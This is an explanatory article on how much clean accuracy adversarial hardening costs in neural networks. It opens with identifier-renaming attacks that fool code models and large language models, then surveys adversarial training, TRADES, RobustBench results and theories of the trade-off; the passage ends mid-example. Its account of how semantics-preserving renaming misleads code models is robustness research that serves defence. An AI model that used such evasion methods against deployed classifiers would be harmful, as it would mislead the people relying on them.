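# The accuracy cost of adversarial robustness in neural networks for code, text and other discrete structured inputs

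## What is adversarial robustness, and how is its cost in accuracy measured?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Much of the research concerns images, but the same problem arises with program code. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested code2vec, a neural network that predicts a method's name from its body, on a short Java method that sorts an array of numbers. The network gave the name `sort` a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, the method still sorted the array, but the network gave the name `contains` a probability of 99.97%. Adding an unused variable, `upperhexdigits`, to the original method instead changed the prediction to `escape`.

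code2vec is a classifier: a function that assigns to each input $x$ one label $y$ from a fixed set, here about 200,000 possible method names. An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong although the correct label has not changed. Both altered methods qualify, since both still sort.

The way a network represents its input helps explain why one name matters so much. Text and code enter the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words, names or symbols. The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. In code, many tokens belong to identifiers, the names that a programmer chooses for variables, functions and fields. A syntax tree records how the program's parts nest (a loop contains a comparison, which contains two array elements). The network in *code2vec* (2018) splits a piece of code into paths through this tree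 and learns an embedding for each path. It combines these embeddings into a weighted average, a list of 384 numbers according to *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020), and uses it to predict a name for the code. A variable that occurs in several places lies on many paths, so renaming it changes many of them.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that identifiers in ordinary code are often useful evidence of what the code does. Relying on them is therefore not a mistake in itself, but they are easy to change. A feature is fragile if it predicts the label on ordinary data but an adversary can alter it.

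A study of robustness must first fix which changes an attacker may make, because an attacker who could rewrite the whole input would always succeed. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains every version of $x$ the attacker may choose, including $x$ itself. For images, it commonly contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. For code, Yefet and colleagues allowed the attacker to rename one local variable or add one unused declaration. Both are semantics-preserving transformations, edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Renaming preserves behaviour only if it covers every occurrence of the variable and the new name is not already in use. Shen and colleagues also exclude programs that look up names while running, and they check that the syntax trees before and after are identical except for the renamed identifiers.

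Discrete structured inputs consist of separate symbols and must obey a grammar or other rules. Examples include natural language, source code, program files, logical formulas and graphs. Unlike a pixel, which can be made slightly brighter, a variable name can only be replaced by another name, and a careless replacement may stop the program from compiling.

### Two training objectives

Training adjusts a network's weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Standard training minimises the expected loss on unaltered examples:

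$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which the examples come, and in practice an average over a finite training set stands in for the expectation. Altered inputs play no part in this objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the adversary move first:

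$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training alternates between the inner maximum and the outer minimum. For each small batch of training examples, it holds the network's weights fixed and searches each example's perturbation set for the version with the highest loss. It then holds those versions fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on them. The next batch needs a new search because the updated network has different weak points.

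For images, the inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. PGD finds an input with high loss, though not necessarily the highest in the set. Programs can't be changed in such small steps, so they need other search methods.

Adversarial training has many variants. Yefet and colleagues, for instance, minimised the sum of the loss on the original program and the loss on an altered version found with a single search step. Even with only one step, training took about three times as long. They compared this method with other defences, some of which filter the input and leave the network unchanged. Hardening is the general term for any change to a model or its training that aims to raise robustness. Data augmentation, which adds randomly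 altered copies of the training examples without searching for the worst ones, can also serve as hardening, and studies of code do not always distinguish it from adversarial training.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model $f$ gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every alteration in the perturbation set. For $n$ test inputs,

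$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big], \qquad A_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i \text{ for all } x' \in S(x_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One bad variable name is enough for a program to drop out of the second sum. Since $S(x)$ includes the unaltered input, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

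Average accuracy on altered inputs is a different quantity, and it can rise even when some previously correct answers become wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports such a case for language models that write checkable statements about circuit designs. After the researchers renamed the identifiers in the designs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose by 9.8 points, but the model got 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously got right wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, but 10.2% of its previously correct answers became wrong.

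For some code tasks an F1 score takes the place of accuracy. Take a clone detector, which decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Precision is the share of the pairs it flags that really are clones, and recall is the share of real clones that it flags. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. F1 is useful when one class is rare, because a detector that never flags anything would have high accuracy but zero recall. A detector can have a high F1 on unaltered code without being robust. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) covers 25 combinations of detector and dataset that start above 90% F1, and 21 of them lose at least 10 points after a full set of behaviour-preserving rewrites is applied to the code.

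Clean accuracy is easy to compute, but robust accuracy usually is not, because the perturbation set is too large to try in full. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still gets right. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but a stronger attack might find failures that this one missed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

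A network can look much more robust against random changes than against a guided attack. Yefet and colleagues tested code2vec on programs it had originally named correctly. When the attacker tried randomly chosen variable names, 34.10% of the network's predictions survived. When the attacker used the network's gradients to choose the names, with the same number of trials, 6.00% survived. Testing only random names would therefore have given a robustness figure more than five times as high as the guided search did. Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

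The same caution applies to recent language models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python functions, then replaced the variable names with names drawn at random from popular Python projects. Accuracy fell from 99.24% to 75.75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and from 99.24% to 98.37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers did not search for the names that would cause the most errors, so Gemini's robust accuracy under renaming is at most 98.37% and may be much lower.

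Weak attacks have also inflated published robustness figures for images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, on more than 50 published models. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models. Testing a model with the same attack used to train it is a common error. Carlini and colleagues warn that the model may have adapted to that attack, and they recommend attacks designed around the defence in question. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a useful check, in which evaluators modify the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist and then see whether the attack finds them. If it does not, its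 failure against the original model is little evidence of robustness.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration in the perturbation set changes the model's answer on a given input. Some guarantees are trivial. For example, if every variable name is replaced with the same blank symbol before the code reaches the network, renaming variables cannot change its answer. Most guarantees require heavy computation, and the method may fail to find a proof even when the model is robust. The true robust accuracy is therefore at least the share of test inputs that are both correct and certified, and at most the accuracy under the best known attack.

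Even an exact robust accuracy would be an average over the test set, so a value of 90% doesn't measure how easily the model can be defeated on the inputs where it is weakest. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tries to address this by looking for those inputs directly.

### The accuracy cost

The accuracy cost of hardening is the clean accuracy of a normally trained model minus that of a hardened one:

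$$\text{cost} = A_{\text{clean}}(\text{standard}) - A_{\text{clean}}(\text{hardened})$$

A negative cost is a gain in accuracy. The following table gives invented figures for two networks that predict method names, tested on the same programs.

| Model (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random renaming | Accuracy under searched renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92% | 55% | 10% |
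| Adversarial training | 88% | 80% | 61% |

The accuracy cost is 92 − 88 = 4 percentage points. The last column gives the best available estimate of robust accuracy, which improves by 51 points. Someone who saw only the random-renaming column would find an improvement of 25 points and believe that the standard model withstands more than half of all attacks. The choice of attack changes the measured improvement in robustness but not the accuracy cost.

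Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. In the invented example, if all errors count equally, the hardened model gets more answers right overall only when adversaries alter more than about 7% of the inputs. This threshold is the 4-point loss in clean accuracy divided by 55, because an attack lowers the standard model's accuracy by 82 points and the hardened model's by 27.

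The subtraction is meaningful only if the two models differ only in hardening, with the same training data, architecture, number of training updates, tuning effort and test set. Suppose the hardened model in the table had received twice as many updates as the standard model, and the standard model would have reached 94% with that many. The accuracy cost would then be 6 points, not 4. Studies that harden a finished model by training it further are especially prone to this error, since some of any gain may come from the extra training. Even with the same number of updates, adversarial training takes more computing time because each update includes a search.

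Robust accuracy depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and had fallen to 48.6% by the end of training. Two groups using the same method could therefore report figures about 8 points apart because they saved the network at different times.

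Tuning has effects of similar size. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind published adversarial training methods and found little consistency. The number of passes through the training data, for example, ranged from 30 to 300. A slightly different weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. Their experiments also show that a weak attack can fail to reveal a loss of robustness. When they cut short the inner search during training, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56% and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack barely changed (53.58% to 53.22%), but accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

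The choice of test set can also bias the comparison. Yefet and colleagues kept only the test programs that the original code2vec had named correctly, which makes sense for studying attacks, because an attack needs a correct answer to overturn. But the original network then scores 100% by construction, and every other network can only tie or do worse, including an unhardened copy retrained from a different random start. Part of any accuracy loss measured this way may therefore not come from hardening, and any gain in accuracy would be missed.

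## How much accuracy does robustness cost in image recognition?

### The first measurements

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network twice on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Clean accuracy was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a difference of 7.9 points. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, which has since become the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of the test images correctly. A normally trained network gets almost none right under a strong attack. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, lists a normally trained network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

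Clean accuracy fell much less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It dropped from 99.2% to 98.8%, although the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The hardened network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Very small networks that they trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, even though standard training could make networks of that size accurate.

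### An adjustable weight on robustness

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They started by splitting the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{robust}} = (1 - A_{\text{clean}}) + B$$

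Here $B$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered but wrong under some allowed alteration. The hardened CIFAR-10 network above misclassifies 54.2% of inputs under attack. It gets 12.7% of inputs wrong even without an attack, and the other 41.5% ($B$) wrong only under attack.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. Write $p_\theta(x)$ for the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible labels of $x$, and $d$ for a measure of how far apart two such lists are. TRADES then solves

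$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{x'\in S(x)} d\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the standard training loss. The second is large when some allowed alteration changes the network's prediction a lot, whether or not the prediction was correct. Since the second term does not use the label $y$, unlabelled images can contribute to it too. The weight $\beta$ (which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$) sets the balance between the two terms. At $\beta = 0$, TRADES is the same as standard training. With a very large $\beta$, the second term dominates, and a network can make that term zero by giving the same answer for every image.

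The search for $x'$ has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original image the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and attacked each resulting network with 20-step PGD. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with the row above.

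| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.7 |

The first points of robustness reduce clean accuracy much less than the last ones, so a single figure for the accuracy lost means little unless it is reported with the robust accuracy achieved. On MNIST, with a weaker attack than the one above, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the same range of $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

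A better method can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. On a wide network that reached 95.29% with standard training, TRADES with $\beta = 1$ gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% and 47.04% under the same attack. Raising $\beta$ to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD to 56.61%, so the loss of clean accuracy compared with standard training grew from 6.7 to 10.4 points. The stronger AutoAttack later reduced the $\beta = 6$ network's robust accuracy to 53.08%.

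### More data and larger networks

Most of the progress since then has come with more training images and larger networks. RobustBench makes it possible to follow this on one scale, because it runs the same attacks on every model and replaces the result whenever someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries, all for the 8/255 limit:

| Training | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
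|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two entries from 2020 come from one paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and use the same architecture. Training on extra photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. Among the paper's models trained with extra photographs, moving from a 28-layer network to a wider 70-layer one added 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 of robust accuracy. Raising $\beta$ in TRADES, by contrast, increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

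Generated images come from a separate model trained to produce new pictures like those in the training set. The 2023 entry, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used 50 million of them, a thousand times as many images as CIFAR-10's training set contains.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the source of the last entry, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how far this can go. They trained many networks and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. They found that earlier record holders had used computing power inefficiently, and set a new record by better balancing network size and data. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power is used. The researchers then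 showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point. Some of these images no longer matched their labels and so shouldn't count as adversarial examples, which means part of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the test.

The best robust network in the table is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the normally trained one. This difference probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the normally trained network is much smaller and was trained without generated images. The best standard models are far more accurate than either. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) reports 99.5% on CIFAR-10 for a large network first trained on about 300 million other photographs. That is 5.8 points above the best robust network, but the gap also reflects differences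 in data and architecture.

Both clean and robust accuracy are lower on harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes, and the most robust model that RobustBench lists for it has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. A mixed classifier, which combines the outputs of an accurate standard network and a robust one, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. It gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. However, some of the gain may come from extra data used to train the standard network, and users have to run two networks instead of one.

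### The exchange rate in recent work

Research on better training methods usually keeps the data and the network fixed, which makes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy easier to see. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared 12 earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. One of the strongest was ReBAT, which averages the network's weights during training to limit the late loss of robustness that Rice and colleagues had found. Its developers had also suggested using a stronger adversary later in training, with a perturbation limit of 10/255 instead of 8/255. In Wang and Liu's tests, the stronger adversary cut clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

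That is a loss of 4.5 points of clean accuracy for a gain of 0.2 points in robustness, and even that gain is doubtful, because results can vary by as much between runs. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar network three times with each of four common methods, and the AutoAttack results for each method varied by 0.17 to 0.37 points. ReBAT's gain looked five times as large under the weaker PGD attack (55.77% to 56.79%). At this end of the curve, then, a stronger training adversary adds almost no robustness.

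Ordinary adversarial training pushes a network to respond to an original image and an altered version of it in nearly the same way. Wang and Liu added a penalty that instead encourages a gradual change, so that an image halfway between the two produces an output about halfway between theirs. On ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. But when they added the penalty to MART, another variant of adversarial training, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points while robust accuracy rose by 0.3.

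*Robust Alignment* starts with an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a network adversarially. They picked out the training images that it classified correctly but that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength could make it misclassify. They then trained again with weaker alterations for these images only. Robust accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy varied with the strength of the alterations and improved at a suitable reduced strength. When they instead weakened the alterations for all the other images, robustness fell sharply. So at least part of the usual loss of clean accuracy is unnecessary, because full-strength attacks on the most vulnerable training images cause it without making the network more robust.

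Their method uses weaker alterations for those images, together with a penalty similar in spirit to Wang and Liu's. Added to ReBAT, it reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. Gains of under one point on both measures are typical of this line of work. On a wide 28-layer network, the basic version reached 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy without extra data. RobustBench's normally trained network with the same architecture has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by about 7.2 points. In 2017 the loss was 7.9 points on a slightly deeper network. Nine years of better training methods have considerably increased robustness, with roughly the same loss of accuracy.

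The attack behind any claim of a much better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy needs a close look. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that a fixed weighted sum combines the clean and adversarial losses poorly, because the two often pull the network's weights in opposite directions. They instead adjust the balance at each update according to the angle between the two gradients. On ResNet-18, they report that clean accuracy rises from 82.39% to 86.59% and accuracy under PGD from 47.03% to 74.42%. The PGD result would put a small network above the best one on RobustBench, and it falls only to 70.33% when the attacker's limit rises fourfold, to 32/255. PGD probably missed some adversarial examples, and a stronger version of the attack did lower accuracy at 8/255 to 63.01%.

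Developers build many of today's image classifiers by fine-tuning a network that has already learned from millions of images, which means training it further on a smaller collection for the task at hand. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness during fine-tuning in 231 models, using seven fine-tuning methods and an attack limit of only 1/255. The study measures how much robustness models lose as their accuracy grows. It doesn't measure how much hardening reduces accuracy, because none of the models were hardened.

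During fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 object categories, robust accuracy first rose with clean accuracy and peaked at about 25% after roughly 400 updates. It then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy settled near 90%. The decline was mild on CIFAR-10 and steep on datasets with finer distinctions, such as 200 species of bird, where most of the robustness disappeared as clean accuracy gained its last 10 points or so. On most datasets, fine-tuning every weight gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than adding small trainable modules inside the network.

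### Adversarial examples that raise accuracy

Adversarial examples can also make a network more accurate on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) added adversarial images to the training data from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method, AdvProp, raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the most accurate networks of its time, by 0.7 percentage points. Larger networks benefited more than smaller ones.

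The method depends on a change to batch normalisation, a common type of layer that keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. During training, the layer subtracts the mean of the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Adversarial images produce different means and standard deviations inside the network than ordinary images do. If both kinds pass through the same layer, it normalises them with statistics computed from the mixture, which match neither kind.

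AdvProp therefore has two sets of normalisation layers, one for ordinary images and one for adversarial images, and uses nearly all the other weights for both. For each batch, it uses the adversarial set to search for adversarial versions of the images. It computes the loss on the original images with the ordinary set and the loss on the altered images with the adversarial set, then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. After training, the network keeps only the ordinary set, so at test time it combines shared weights trained on both kinds of image with normalisation statistics from ordinary images alone.

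Xie and colleagues aimed to improve clean accuracy, and they also found gains on photographs with noise, blur or unusual content. Their 0.7-point gain is therefore not evidence that making a network withstand AutoAttack improves its clean accuracy.

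## Why does training for robustness lower accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the loss of accuracy, each suggesting a different remedy, and more than one may apply to the same network. Adversarial training may stop a network from using evidence that an attacker could change. The training set may be too small, or the network may have too few weights, for a model that is both accurate and robust. The perturbation set may be so wide that it includes inputs whose correct label is different.

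### Fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ independent features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

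Here $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ is the normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the feature $x_1$ alone predicts the label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is almost useless alone, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

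An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ cannot change the sign of $x_1$, but can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The sign of the weak features' average is then wrong 99.87% of the time.

A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem. After the attack, the weak features of an example with label +1 have exactly the distribution that they normally have for label −1. If $x_1$ is +1, the altered example looks just like an ordinary example with label −1 whose $x_1$ happens to be wrong. A classifier is therefore right about the altered example exactly as often as it is wrong about the ordinary one. Let $e_1$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples whose $x_1$ matches the label, and $e_2$ its error rate on those whose $x_1$ does not. Then

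$$\text{clean error} = p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = p\,e_2 + (1-p)\,e_1.$$

If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, the first equation gives $e_2 \le (\delta - p\,e_1)/(1-p)$. Putting this into the second gives

$$A_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \;-\; \frac{2p-1}{1-p}\,e_1 \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

because $p$ is at least one half. For $p = 0.95$ the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy ($\delta = 0.01$) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches 95% on both measures. Every point of clean accuracy above 95% thus lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier was trained, so more data would not help.

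Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the resulting classifier depends on the training method. With slightly larger means for the weak features ($\eta = 4/\sqrt{d}$), standard training gives a linear classifier above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and the classifier's clean and robust accuracy are both $p$. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. When they used standard training on only the most predictive pixels and then gradually added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

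Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for fragile features in photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that computes a number from the input $x$. For labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. A useful feature is fragile (they write "non-robust") if that average falls below zero when an attacker replaces each $x$ with the $x'$ in $S(x)$ that minimizes $y f(x')$.

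The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set is full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained on these images scored 63.3% on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set, where guessing would give 10% and training on the original images gave 95.3%. The only evidence for the new labels was in the small alterations, so the alterations must contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images.

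A small part of the 63.3% could come from robust features that the alterations also changed slightly. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the experiment, in which all images of a given class received the same wrong label. Relying on robust features would now lower test accuracy, because those features were consistently associated with the wrong class, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

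They also made training images that mostly lacked fragile features. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. Standard training on these images produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness.

These experiments show that fragile features are highly predictive on their own. The argument about accuracy also requires that fragile features contain information that robust features lack, which the experiments do not settle. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which standard training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

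Some training images may depend on fragile features much more than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. They then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images:

| Training images | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
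|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Models learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones under standard training, but learned very little from the hard images under adversarial training. One would expect this if the hard images have few robust features.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set lowered the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.19% to 84.70%, but raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%. Lee and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained network mostly memorises the hard images. In one test, a network reached up to 100% accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images if it had trained on them, and 0% if it had not. The 0% is less surprising because the researchers had chosen these images for being difficult to classify. Instead of removing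 hard images, they also tried training the network to give the correct label less than full probability, with a larger reduction for harder images. This raised robust accuracy to 54.03% and kept clean accuracy almost the same, at 87.13%.

### Too little data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a learner can need far more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. In their model, an input with label $y$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(y\theta^*, \sigma^2 I)$. The two classes cluster around $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, with independent noise in every coordinate. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt{d}$, and the noise level $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

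A learner that sees a single labeled example $(x, y)$ can use $w = yx$ as its weights and predict the sign of $w \cdot x$ for new inputs, and with high probability this rule has at most 1% clean error. If an attacker can change each of the $d$ input coordinates by up to $\epsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples to reach 1% robust error, unless $\epsilon$ is tiny. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing against this attacker.

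A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples gives $\theta^*$ plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. On an ordinary input, the score $y(w \cdot x)$ is about $d$, and the errors in the weights largely cancel out. An attacker can push every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so that the errors add up instead, and they lower the score by about $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To keep this below $d$, the learner needs $n$ to exceed roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. (If each feature can take only two values, rounding the input first removes the need for extra examples.)

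Schmidt and colleagues also saw signs of a data shortage on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified all its training images correctly even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

The theorem explains low robust accuracy better than lost clean accuracy, because in the Gaussian model the same averaged weights suit both clean and robust classification. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains the loss by showing that extra training examples can increase the error on ordinary inputs even if every example is correctly labeled.

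Their setting is linear regression without noise. The correct answer for an input $x$ is exactly $x \cdot \theta^*$, and the learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits all its training examples. The following example uses invented numbers but follows their three-dimensional illustration. Suppose the true weights are $\theta^* = (1, 0, 1)$ and the only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with the answer 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this example is $(0, 0, 1)$.

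Suppose an adversary can add $(1, 1, -1)$ to any input. This leaves the correct answer unchanged, since $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The training example becomes $(1, 1, 0)$. Its correct answer is still 1, but the learned weights give 0. Training on both versions produces the weights $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The adversary's change no longer affects the output, so the model is robust.

Whether it is also better on ordinary inputs depends on how those inputs vary. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, and that the average squares of the first two are $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 9$. The expected squared error is then the squared error in the first weight plus nine times the squared error in the second:

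| Training data | Learned weights | Expected squared error on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 × 1² + 9 × 0² = 1 |
| The original and altered examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 2.5 |
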